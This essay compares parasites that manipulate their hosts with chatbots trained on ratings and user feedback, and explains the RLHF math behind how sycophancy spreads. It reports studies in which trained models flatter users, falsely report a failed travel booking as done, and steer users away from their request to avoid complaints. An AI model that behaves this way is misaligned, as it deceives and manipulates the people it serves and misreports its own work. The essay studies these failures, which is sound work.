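# When the person an AI influences is also the person who rewards it

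## Who does the selecting, and who is being influenced?

Host manipulation is a change in a host's behaviour that a parasite causes and that helps the parasite spread. A standard example is *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in members of the cat family (*The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour*). The scent of cat urine attracts infected mice, so cats are more likely to eat them. Hafer‐Hahmann (2026), in *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, mentions this case alongside worms that drive grasshoppers into water, where the worms reproduce, and a nematode that makes ants look like berries in plain view of birds. In these examples, the host dies and the parasite completes its life cycle.

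Chatbots influence people too, and companies train them partly on people's approval. When a person marks one answer as better than another or presses a thumbs-up button, training makes similar answers more common. Correct answers, flattery and convincing falsehoods can all spread this way if readers approve of them. The mouse has no comparable power over *Toxoplasma*, because the parasite gains when a cat eats the mouse, whatever the mouse prefers. Readers can refuse to reward influence they dislike, but only if they notice it.

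### Selection without intention

Comparing a parasite with a chatbot requires a sense of selection broad enough for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 formulation, which reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and the tendency to do well passes at least partly from parents to offspring. Darwin used wolves as an example. Longer-legged wolves catch more prey, so fewer of them starve and they leave more long-legged young, though no wolf tries to lengthen its descendants' legs. Darwin compared the process to the work of animal breeders, who choose which dogs or pigeons will mate, but in nature no one chooses, and which animals survive to reproduce depends on hunger, predators and disease.

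Philosophers still argue about the exact conditions for evolution by natural selection. Some populations satisfy Lewontin's list without evolving, and at least one author has tried to drop reproduction from the list. Under a looser definition that covers both parasites and language models, selection is any process in which some variants succeed more than others and the successful ones persist or become more common.

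A language model supplies variation because it draws each response from a range of possible ones, so the same question can produce a blunt answer one time and a warm one the next. Ratings create the difference in success. Retention comes from adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that well-rated kinds of response become more probable. Responses have no offspring, but because a company decides what counts as success, the process is closer to pigeon breeding than to the evolution of *Toxoplasma*. Like the parasite's evolution, it requires no intention. If a misleading sentence happens to earn high ratings, training will make such sentences more common even when nothing in the model represents the rater or aims to deceive anyone. A trained model might come to do either, which would matter for its behaviour in new situations, but the reinforcement does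 not depend on it.

The selector is whoever or whatever determines which variants succeed. The target is the organism or person whose behaviour or judgment the variant influences. For the parasite *Toxoplasma*, the target is the mouse, but success depends on transmission to a cat. Role merger occurs when the target also supplies the reward.

### From approval to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for turning human approval into changes in a model. It trains the model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats as canonical the version developed at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

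The researchers started from GPT-3, a model that could continue a text but followed instructions poorly. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The model then produced several responses to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. The researchers used these rankings, which covered some 33,000 prompts, to train a second model, called the reward model, to score responses in place of the contractors. Finally, the main model answered some 31,000 prompts without any human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the main model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a set of probabilities over possible responses. The cycle can then repeat with new comparisons of the updated policy's responses.

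Suppose someone submits a poem and asks what is wrong with it. One response names two weak lines and another calls the poem moving. If raters tend to prefer the praise in such comparisons, the reward model will tend to score praise higher, even for poems no rater has read, and the policy will drift towards praise. How far it drifts depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the policy towards high-reward responses. Developers usually limit this drift with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

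RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes a combination of imitation, preference training such as RLHF, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems, where the reward does not depend on anyone's approval. Other AI models also make many of the comparisons that people once made. Human judgments are still used, and for the most popular models they come from professional workforces.

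A company can also train a model on feedback from its users, such as thumbs up, thumbs down or continued use. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give three reasons to do so: the data are free, they track the satisfaction that keeps people on a platform, and they could help a model adapt to individuals. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried this at Meta with the heart emoji that people can attach to a response from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a heart. They used this prediction as one of three rewards. The other two, for helpfulness and safety, drew on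 the judgments of paid annotators. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, similarly added a reward signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

### Four roles

Asking only who rewards a model overlooks other roles. Someone receives the influence, someone or something supplies the reward, someone may set the procedure that turns rewards into lasting changes in the model, and someone bears any harm the influence causes.

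Ouyang and colleagues openly described the many parties involved in their project. Contractors chose between responses, but the researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, and the contractors could not see the context in which a prompt or an answer would appear. The results would affect the customers' own users and people who had never used the product. The table shows who fills each role for a parasite such as *Toxoplasma* and for the two kinds of training in their pure form.

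| Role | Parasite | Model trained on paid raters | Model trained on its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it influence? | The current host, such as a mouse | The rater in training; users after release | The user |
| Who supplies the payoff? | The next host, such as a cat that eats the mouse | The rater | The user |
| Who sets the selection procedure? | No one | The developer | The developer |
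| Who bears the harm? | The current host | Mostly users and the people their decisions affect | Users and the people their decisions affect |

Paid raters, whom companies hire to judge outputs, are an intermediate case. The rater reads the response, so a response that earns reward by misleading has to mislead the rater. To that extent, the person being influenced is also the person giving the reward. But the rater usually did not ask the question and will not act on the answer. If a rater approves a plausible but wrong answer about tax, the user who files the return might be penalized, but the rater will not be. Williams and colleagues add that the model generally has no information about the rater who will judge it, so training can reinforce only what works on raters on average. A user's own messages carry information about that user, which allows training to reinforce different behaviour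 towards different people. Raters are more like users when they hold the conversations themselves, as they did in some of Anthropic's early work.

Practitioners have not settled whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. Lambert, who credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question, notes that the two jobs are hard to separate in a long conversation, because the person typing has to pick a response on the spot for the exchange to continue. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that combining the jobs makes models more sycophantic, since a rater who shares the misconception in a prompt will favour the response that repeats it.

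The same people ask the questions, read the answers, reward them and live with the results only when a model trains on its own users' reactions. Even then, this is true of users as a group, not of each person. One user's thumbs-up changes how the model later answers other people, and a user who never rates anything still gets the behaviour that others rewarded. Where users mark one message in a thousand, as on Meta's chatbot, the people who react most often decide which behaviour everyone else gets.

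The developer remains a separate party under both kinds of training. OpenAI says that the choice and weighting of reward signals shape a model's final behaviour, and the company controls both. Han and colleagues trained versions with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts while holding helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, so even in the version that gave users the most influence, the reward depended largely on paid annotators. The developer also decides which reactions count and over what period. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A developer can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did within days of releasing the April update.

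*Toxoplasma* has no counterpart to the developer. But the developer is not neutral, because users' approval is also good for business. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that maximises the time people spend on a platform, which is not necessarily what those people want.

### Raising the rating without improving the answer

Ratings can rise because answers get better. Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. But a rating records a person's reaction, so a response can earn a higher rating even if its answer is no better, or is worse. It can please the person, mislead them about the answer, or change what they want or believe. Williams and colleagues obtained examples of each by training models on feedback from users simulated by other language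 models.

Pleasing the user is the simplest case. When simulated users asked about politically divisive topics in a way that revealed their opinions, the model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a person when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, apply the word to any unwanted approval-seeking. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, which excludes errors a model makes out of ignorance, whatever the user thinks. A model can also try to please users without agreeing with any belief. Han and colleagues found that putting too much weight on hearts led to repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which can earn a heart but add nothing to the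 answer.

Misleading a person changes what they believe they have received, not what they want. In another of the simulations, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, and the user rewarded it with a thumbs-up even though no booking existed.

In the same setting, training also produced responses that discouraged users from wanting what they had asked for. After a failed booking, the model would cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Users who gave up the trip would then have no reason to complain about the missing booking.

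Manipulation is influence that works by misinforming a person or bypassing their judgment, whether or not anything intends it. The false report of a booking qualifies. The question about the weather also qualifies because it diverts the user from the real problem, the error. If a storm had been closing the airports, the same words would have been good advice. Flattery can be manipulative, but isn't always. A user may enjoy a warm sign-off without being misled by it, while praise that persuades a writer to send out an unready manuscript bypasses the writer's judgment.

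If a company waited before collecting ratings, it would catch some of these responses but not others. The traveller with the false booking will probably learn the truth at the airport, and would then give a bad rating. Someone who dropped a trip because the model made them doubt it may stay content with the advice and give it the same high rating a month later.

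## Where does the payoff come from when one organism manipulates another?

A chatbot's response is rewarded as soon as the user presses thumbs-up, even if the user later regrets taking the advice. *Toxoplasma* gets no such reward from a rat, and it benefits from changing the rat's behaviour only if the change gets the parasite into another host.

### From the rat to the cat

*Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection* (Tong, Pavey and colleagues, 2021) describes the parasite's route between hosts. The parasite reproduces sexually in a cat's small intestine and forms hardy capsules called oocysts, which leave the cat in its faeces. An animal that swallows them becomes an intermediate host, in which the parasite multiplies only asexually. It first divides quickly and spreads through the body, then forms slow-growing cysts, typically in the brain, liver and muscle, that can last for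 the rest of the host's life. When a cat eats an animal with these cysts, the parasite reproduces sexually again.

Laboratory rats fear the smell of cats even if they have never met a cat. If a researcher puts a few drops of cat urine in one corner of a box, a healthy rat avoids that corner, but a rat infected with *Toxoplasma* does not, and some infected rats approach the smell. The most popular explanation is that cats catch more of the fearless rats.

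If so, the loss of fear benefits the parasite only by getting more infected rats eaten by cats. It would bring no benefit in a place without cats, or if cats caught timid rats as often as bold ones. *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association* (Vyas, 2015) explains that infecting a cat lets the parasite recombine its genes sexually and reach plant-eating animals, which would never catch it by eating meat. But the parasite can persist without cats, as Tong and colleagues note, because meat-eaters catch it from their prey and mothers pass it to their young. How strongly selection favours fearless rats therefore depends on how much of the parasite's spread goes through cats, which nobody has measured.

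The biologist Richard Dawkins used the term extended phenotype for effects like this, which an organism's genes have outside its own body. Suppose that *Toxoplasma* parasites differ genetically in how much they reduce a rat's fear. If cats eat more of the fearless rats, the parasites inside those rats produce more oocysts, and genes that reduce fear become more common among parasites. Cloutier (2013), a review of the book *Host manipulation by parasites*, reports Dawkins's view that such behaviour works against the host's own genes. The parasite's genes benefit from the behaviour of a brain that the rat's genes built.

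### Parasites that are not ready to move

If the payoff comes from reaching the next host, the timing of the manipulation should matter. Many parasitic worms grow inside one animal until they can survive in the predator that eats it. Worms that are swallowed too early die, so they should make their host easier to catch only once they have matured.

Hafer‐Hahmann tested this by combining 207 studies of worms that reach their next host when it eats the current one. The analysis reported effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between infected and uninfected animals, measured in standard deviations. Positive values mean that infected animals behaved or looked in ways likely to expose them to predators.

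| Worms in the host | Estimated effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mature, ready for the next host | 0.72 | 0.35 to 1.09 |
| Immature | 0.08 | −0.32 to 0.44 |
| Changing from immature to mature | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.70 |
| Mature and immature together | 0.74 | 0.36 to 1.12 |

If the measurements follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.72 puts the average host of a mature worm at greater risk than about three-quarters of uninfected animals. Hosts carrying both kinds of worm behaved like hosts of mature worms, even though the immature worms die if a predator eats the host. The effect was larger when researchers exposed hosts to the right predator or its cues than when there was no predator.

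Most of these studies measured behaviour, such as activity or choice of habitat, not whether predators caught infected animals more often. The studies that did check this gave an even larger estimate for mature worms, 1.04, but with a wide interval of 0.31 to 1.82. Small, imprecise studies tended to report the biggest effects, which is strong evidence of publication bias. Hafer‐Hahmann's model adjusts for this bias but cannot recover unpublished results.

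Theorists expected immature worms to make their hosts more cautious. Some species do this, but there was no clear effect on average. The strength of manipulation also did not clearly depend on traits such as the host's size or lifespan, which Hafer‐Hahmann used as rough guides to how much predation hosts face. A worm's ancestry explained less than 1% of the variation, which fits the view that manipulation has evolved many times. The analysis included any change that might plausibly help transmission, so it cannot show how many of the changes are adaptations of the parasite.

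### Manipulation, illness or defence

An infected animal may behave oddly because illness has made it weak or confused, or because it is fighting the infection, rather than because the behavior helps the parasite spread. Many cold-blooded animals, for example, move somewhere warm when they fall ill, and the resulting fever can kill the pathogen. Biologists therefore ask whether a change in behavior helps or harms the parasite, and whether illness alone would produce it.

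In *Survival of the feces*, Finnerty, Shine and Brown (2018) asked these questions about a lungworm that infects cane toads in Australia. Adult worms live in the toad's lungs, and their larvae leave in its faeces. The larvae mate outside the toad, and their offspring burrow into another toad from the soil. The worm doesn't need a predator to eat the toad, and a living toad keeps shedding larvae. But the larvae need moisture, so a worm would benefit if its host defecated in wet places.

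The researchers caught 49 toads, some with lungworms and some without, and randomly gave each a deworming drug or a salt solution. Random treatment addresses a common problem in studies of wild animals, that an unusual habit may cause an infection rather than result from it. When the toads could choose between warm and cool areas, those that still had worms reached an average body temperature of 31°C, while the others averaged about 20°C. Toads with worms also left 83% of their droppings in their water dish, compared with 26% for the rest. In the wild, toads with worms defecated an average of 14 metres from water, compared with 36 metres for dewormed toads.

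These habits helped the larvae. After three days, moist soil held 183 living larvae per gram of faeces, while dry soil held only 12. The researchers also kept ten infected toads warm for three days and cool for three. The toads shed 162 larvae per gram when warm and 115 when cool. This counts against the idea that infected toads seek warmth to fight the infection with a fever, since a successful defence should reduce the number of larvae. General weakness would not obviously make a toad seek warm, wet places either.

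The case is good but incomplete. Three days at each temperature is too short to show whether heat eventually kills the adult worms, and Finnerty and colleagues did not measure how many offspring a worm produces over its life. They also found that infected toads lost more water in their faeces, which they suggest may be why the toads stayed near water. If so, a gut disturbance could explain much of the pattern, including behaviour that happens to suit the worm.

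For *Toxoplasma*, much of the dispute concerns how specific the change is. General illness would not easily explain why a rat lost its fear only of cats. House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011), in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii*, describe the effect in rats as specific to cats, with no change in the rats' response to the odours of other predators or in their behaviour in general tests of fear and anxiety.

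In *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020) found a different result in mice. Infected mice were generally less anxious and more exploratory. They touched an experimenter's hand, which healthy mice avoided, and spent more time near an anaesthetised rat. Given a choice of several smells, they investigated fox odour more than healthy mice did, but were not especially attracted to bobcat odour. Mice with more cysts tended to show larger changes, and strains of the parasite that left few cysts had little effect. The researchers linked the changes to brain inflammation.

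A mouse that has lost its fear of everything may still be easier for a cat to catch, so the parasite could still benefit. But such a general loss of fear weakens the argument that only an adaptation could explain the behaviour. Tong and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in the animals and parasites that researchers used. Milder strains in outbred rats tend to produce specific effects, while harsher infections in inbred mice produce more sickness and broader effects.

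### Do cats eat more infected animals?

In 2021, Tong and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether cats ate *Toxoplasma*-infected rodents at a higher rate than uninfected ones. *Toxoplasma gondii infection enhances the kairomonal valence of rat urine* calls a controlled comparison ethically tenuous, because researchers would have to infect animals and then let predators kill them.

Pardo Gil, Hegglin and colleagues (2023), in *High prevalence rates of Toxoplasma gondii in cat-hunted small mammals*, tested animals that pet cats in Switzerland had killed and brought home. They found the parasite's DNA in 7 of 63 water voles killed by cats and in none of 48 trapped by people. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, but the two groups of voles came from different places and mostly from different years. Five of the seven infected voles came from a single village, which supplied only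 17 of the 63. Without that village, the difference would be 2 of 46 against none of 48, which could easily be chance.

The researchers checked whether the places were comparable in one way, by looking for a tapeworm that rodents catch from cat faeces. They found it in 29% of the trapped voles and 23% of those killed by cats, so the trapped voles had lived around cats too. This makes the result suggestive, but a convincing test would need trapped and cat-killed animals from the same sites and seasons. Even that test could show only that cats are more likely to catch infected voles, not whether the parasite evolved to cause this.

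### The missing mechanism

Evidence that a change in a host helps a parasite doesn't show how the parasite causes it. In *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018) complain that most research never establishes this. Researchers confirm that a parasite is present, find a change in the host's hormones or brain chemistry, and connect the two with a plausible story, even though the host's immune system could have produced the same change.

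Herbison and colleagues compare research on *Toxoplasma* in rats with research on smoking. If scientists knew only that smokers' brains released extra dopamine, they would have a correlation. They found the cause by discovering nicotine and the receptors it acts on. Among animals, the best match is the jewel wasp, which injects venom directly into a cockroach's brain. The venom interferes with particular nerve cells so that the cockroach no longer starts walking on its own, and the wasp can then lead it to a burrow. Herbison and colleagues could name no comparable substance for *Toxoplasma* in rats.

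Dopamine and testosterone are candidate explanations for how the parasite changes its host's behaviour. The parasite has two genes resembling those that mammals use to make dopamine, but infected mice still changed their behaviour when researchers deleted one of them. In male rats, infection raises testosterone. Castration prevents the loss of fear, and testosterone infused into the brain reproduces it. Tong and colleagues point out that testosterone from the testes cannot be the whole explanation, because infected females also lose their fear. When they wrote, nobody had identified which of the parasite's genes or proteins were responsible.

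Cloutier applies the same standard to the worms that drive insects into water. A cricket that enters water gets rid of its worm and may survive, so entering the water may be a defense. A benefit to the parasite is therefore not enough to show manipulation, particularly when the host might benefit too.

There is less doubt about the source of the payoff when a developer trains a language model, because the developer chose the reward and can record which responses received it. That does not explain what happened inside the model.

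### How hosts fight back

Once a cat has eaten an infected rat, the rat cannot reverse *Toxoplasma*'s gain. Evolving defences is the main way hosts influence which parasites succeed. Animals that avoid or defeat a parasite tend to have more offspring, so their defences spread, and parasites that cannot overcome those defences die out.

de Roode and Lefèvre (2012), in *Behavioral Immunity in Insects*, separate defences that hurt the parasite from those that only protect the host. Resistance means either preventing infection or stopping the parasite from growing. Tolerance means suffering less from an infection without reducing it. Both help the host survive, but only resistance reduces the parasite's success.

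Some resistance to parasites works immediately. Leaf-cutter ants switch to foraging at night when a fly that lays eggs in them by day is around. Termites groom fungal spores off one another and can remove more than 80% of them. Wood ants bring conifer resin into their nests, where it slows the growth of bacteria and fungi. In each case, the behaviour reduces the parasite's opportunities within the insect's lifetime, even though the tendency to behave this way evolved over many generations.

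Such defences can also evolve because they protect the host's relatives. Honeybees that remove diseased larvae from a hive cannot save those larvae, but they make the rest of the colony less likely to fall ill.

Resistance to *Toxoplasma* also varies, with rats resisting it better than mice. *Host genetic backgrounds* links this difference to rats' higher levels of nitric oxide, but the explanation is unsettled because rats became even more resistant when researchers disabled a gene involved in making nitric oxide. Better resistance to infection also doesn't show that rats have evolved a defence against losing their fear of cats.

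### When the host's choice spreads the parasite

In the examples so far, the animal whose behaviour changes has not been the parasite's next host. Hari Dass, Vasudevan and colleagues (2011), in *Protozoan Parasite Toxoplasma gondii Manipulates Mate Choice in Rats by Enhancing Attractiveness*, reported a case in which it can be. Females of many species avoid males with parasites, but they found that female rats preferred males infected with *Toxoplasma*, and that mating could pass the parasite to the females.

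To test transmission, they mated infected males with uninfected females. They found parasite cysts in the females' reproductive tracts after six of seven matings. Later tests detected the parasite's DNA in the brains of all four females they examined for it, and cysts in 43 of 69 pups.

The preference test used 12 pairs of males, with one infected and one healthy male in each. Each male's urine marked one arm of an enclosure, and a female had 20 minutes to move between the arms. Five to seven females judged each pair, for 72 trials in all. On average, they spent 506 seconds on the infected male's side and 308 on the other, and they favoured the infected male in 53 trials. The trials are not 72 independent tests of infection, because only 12 infected males took part. But in each of the 12 pairs, the typical female preferred the infected male, so it is unlikely that a few unusual males produced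 the result.

The team repeated the test at Stanford with another strain of rat, but this time females chose between samples of soiled bedding, with no males present. Of 36 females, 29 preferred the bedding of infected males, which suggests that smell causes the preference. In a further test with six pairs, females could choose when to approach each male, and they allowed the infected one to mate more often.

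The female is therefore both the target of the altered smell and the next host, and her response provides the parasite's payoff. She doesn't have to intend to reward the parasite or know that it is there, just as a user who enjoys a flattering answer doesn't have to know how training works. She also bears some of the harm, since she and her pups may become infected.

Hari Dass and colleagues argue that the change looks like an adaptation because an engineer who wanted to spread a parasite through mating would make infected males more attractive. A change in speed would not be good evidence, because biologists could explain either faster or slower movement as a way to attract predators. But the argument assumes that *Toxoplasma* often spreads through mating in the wild. The researchers had studied only seven laboratory matings, using males they had injected with the parasite, and they called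 for other groups to verify the result in larger field experiments.

Other evidence is mixed. *α2u-globulins mediate manipulation of host attractiveness in Toxoplasma gondii–Rattus novergicus association* (Vasudevan, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) proposes a mechanism that links the preference to proteins infected males make in the liver. This supports the original finding but is not an independent replication, because it comes from the same laboratory. *Toxoplasma gondii as a Direct Cause of Reproductive Dysfunction* recounts a study, earlier than both papers, in which a colony of wild and laboratory hybrid rats competed for mates in an outdoor enclosure and infection had no effect on mating success. Hari Dass and colleagues suggest that fights between males may have mattered more in the enclosure than the females' preferences, or that the females had little chance to control the pace of mating.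 If wild rats live under similar conditions, the preference may do little to spread the parasite.

The evidence from mice is mixed. *Beyond Latency* includes mice among the animals that show the preference for infected males, but in a test of two laboratory strains, infection made males of one strain less attractive and did not make males of the other more attractive. Tong and colleagues note that researchers have found the parasite in the semen of rats and several other animals, but not of mice. The case in rats shows how a target's choice could deliver a parasite's payoff, but it has not shown that this happens often enough in nature to shape the parasite's evolution.

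If females prefer an infected male, he may father more young, which could partly make up for his greater risk of meeting a cat. Nobody has measured whether it does. An influence can benefit the organism that carries it while harming the one that responds to it.

### Chicks, orchids and purring cats

Other animals and plants give firmer examples of manipulation in which the target's response is the payoff. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the hatchling depends on the host for food. In reed warbler nests, the common cuckoo chick pushes out the warblers' own eggs or young. It needs about as much food as a whole brood but has only one open mouth to show the warblers.

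*Signals of Need in Parent–Offspring Communication and Their Exploitation by the Common Cuckoo* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) explains how a single cuckoo chick gets enough food from reed warblers. The warblers decide how much food to bring partly from the area of open mouth they see and partly from the begging calls they hear. The cuckoo chick's mouth is too small an area on its own, so the chick compensates with very rapid calls that sound like many hungry chicks. The warblers' rule normally serves their own young well, but the cuckoo chick exploits it, and the warblers bring the food the chick needs.

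A pair of warblers could, in principle, refuse to feed a cuckoo chick. Many hosts do resist earlier, by throwing out eggs that look wrong. Cloutier reports that the hosts best at spotting foreign eggs face the cuckoos whose eggs match theirs best, as expected if each side's improvement favoured improvement in the other. Cuckoo chicks that closely resemble the host's own are less common, perhaps because hosts find it harder to evolve defences at that stage, or because researchers have looked less closely. Cuckoo chicks may evolve better ways to obtain food without provoking much resistance from hosts that have already accepted the egg.

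Some brood parasites also adjust their behavior within a lifetime. According to Cloutier, chicks of species that use several kinds of host can learn to imitate the begging calls of the host's own young. This is closer to how a chatbot is trained, because different calls bring different amounts of food and the chick comes to use the ones that work on its hosts.

Some orchids attract male insects by imitating a female's scent and appearance. A male that tries to mate with the flower picks up pollen, which he delivers if he makes the same mistake at another flower. He gets no mate and usually no nectar. The orchid's payoff comes from the insect being fooled twice, so a male that learned from the first flower would be of little use to it.

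Cats also influence the people who feed them. McComb and colleagues (2009), in *The Cry Embedded Within the Purr*, recorded cats purring when they were seeking food and when they were not. They played the recordings at equal volume, and listeners judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant, even if they had never owned a cat. These purrs contained a high-pitched sound resembling a cry. When the researchers removed only that sound, the purrs seemed less urgent. They proposed that the sound exploits mammals' sensitivity to the cries of their young.

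The experiment tested how people judged the sounds, not how much food they gave, so it does not show how well the purr works at home. The person also may not lose anything by responding. Someone who feeds a hungry cat a little sooner has responded to pressure, but has also done what the cat needed. A signal can exploit a human tendency without doing much harm, as with a chatbot's warm sign-off.

Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation*, treated signals in general as a way for one animal to use another's behaviour for its own benefit. The receiver evolves too, and may learn to predict the sender or ignore it. If responding hurts the receiver, they expected senders to evolve louder, more repetitive signals as receivers evolved something like sales resistance. If both sides benefit, signals can become quiet and take little energy, because the receiver has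 no reason to resist.

The cuckoo chick's frantic calling fits the first prediction, but its need to sound like a whole brood would also explain the calling. On this account, loudness is also a poor guide to manipulation in general, since an orchid's scent need not be stronger than a female insect's if a close imitation is enough to attract males.

### What remains of the contrast with AI

Manipulation can pay off through a third party or through the target's own response. When a cat eats a rat infected with *Toxoplasma*, the parasite benefits through the cat, and the rat does not do the selecting. In other cases the target provides the payoff. Reed warblers feed the cuckoo, insects carry the orchid's pollen, and female rats may spread *Toxoplasma* by choosing infected mates. A chatbot trained on its users' reactions belongs to this second group, which existed long before anyone trained a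 model on human ratings.

An animal can supply a payoff without controlling it, as the warbler also shows. The parents could starve the chick, but they feed it because its calls influence the judgment they would need to refuse. Similarly, a user who believes an AI's false report of a completed booking could give it a low rating, but the report has influenced the judgment they would use to rate it.

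The distinction between resistance and tolerance also applies here. Someone who recognises flattery and ignores it, but still presses thumbs-up because the answer was pleasant, avoids the harm without changing what the model learns. Withholding the thumbs-up is closer to resistance, but one person's refusal has a small effect because training pools the reactions of many users. By contrast, a chick would lose its whole food supply if both warbler parents stopped feeding it.

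Rewarding the manipulator also takes less from a user than from a warbler. Feeding a cuckoo exhausts the warbler, which usually raises none of its own young that season, so selection strongly favours warblers that avoid it. Pressing a button takes a user almost no effort. Any harm comes from believing or acting on the answer, perhaps much later, and it may fall on someone else. Users therefore have less reason to be careful with the reward than the warbler has to be careful with food.

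People, however, can discover a deception, warn others and change how they rate answers within days, without waiting for evolution. The developer, who has no counterpart in the warbler's case, can also change what counts as success by adding judges who were not part of the conversation or by checking whether the booking exists.

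## How does a rater's approval change a model?

Once a developer decides what counts as success, training makes successful kinds of response more common. For standard RLHF, researchers can calculate exactly how much more common, at least in an idealised case. Their formula closely matches one biologists use for natural selection.

### The objective and its solution

Call the prompt *x* and a response *y*. Before training, the policy gives that response with probability π₀(y | x). The reward model gives it a score, r(x, y). For each prompt, training looks for the new policy π that maximises

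average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first part is the average score of the new policy's responses. The second is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it is the natural logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), averaged over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the policies match, and large when the new policy often gives responses that the starting policy rarely gave.

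β is the optimisation pressure. When β is large, the penalty counts for little and the policy can move further in pursuit of reward. Conventions vary: in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), β multiplies the penalty, so a large β there means weak pressure.

Shapira and colleagues start their analysis of sycophancy from the known solution to this problem:

π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

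Here π₁ is the policy that maximises the objective, and exp means e (about 2.72) raised to the power in brackets. The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a weight that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the average weight under the starting policy, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For any policy π, the objective equals [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π₁)] / β. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π is π₁ and positive otherwise, so only π₁ maximizes the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a belief update, with the starting policy as the prior belief and the reward as evidence.

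Only differences in reward matter, because adding 10 to every score would multiply every weight by the same amount and Z(x) would cancel it out. A response that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards, so in this idealised picture training can make flattery more common only if the starting model sometimes produced it.

### Which behaviours spread

A user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can. The model could agree in many different words, so the useful question is what happens to agreement in general. Let g(x, y) measure a behaviour. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Shapira and colleagues prove that

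average g under π₁ − average g under π₀ = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the starting policy's responses to the prompt. It is positive when responses that show more of the behaviour tend to have larger weights. Since Z is always positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive.

George Price, a former chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published a very similar equation for natural selection in 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives a version that is easy to compare:

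change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

In this equation, z is a trait, w is an individual's reproductive success, or fitness, and W is the population's average fitness. The first term is selection, which spreads a trait when individuals with more of it leave more offspring. In the second term, E means the average over the population and Δz is the difference in the trait between offspring and their parents. This term covers every other source of change, such as mutation.

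In training, the second term of Price's equation is zero because training changes a response's probability, not its traits. For example, a response saying that muscle turns into fat agrees with the same false belief before and after training. If w is exp(βr), Price's selection term becomes the result that Shapira and colleagues proved. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation step by step to a small policy with a fixed list of prompts and responses, adding up the covariances to track a trait through training.

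| In the Price equation | Parasites | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share of each variant | Its share of the parasite population | The response's probability under π₀ |
| Trait, z | For example, how much the parasite reduces a rat's fear | For example, whether the response agrees with the user |
| Success, w | Successful transmission | exp(βr) |
| Average success, W | Average transmission | Z |

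Suppose 30 of every 100 parasites carry a trait, and carriers leave e (about 2.72) times as many descendants as the others. If each of the other 70 leaves one descendant, the 30 carriers leave about 82. Carriers then make up 82 of 152, or about 54%, of the next generation.

Suppose that a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and that every agreeing answer earns 1 more reward than every correction. At β = 1, each agreeing answer gets e times the weight of a correction, so by the same arithmetic, agreement rises from 30% to 54%. At β = 2, the weight is e², or about 7.39, times as large as a correction's, and agreement reaches 76%. Doubling the optimisation pressure has the same effect in this example as a second generation of selection with the same advantage, which would also bring the parasite's trait to 76%.

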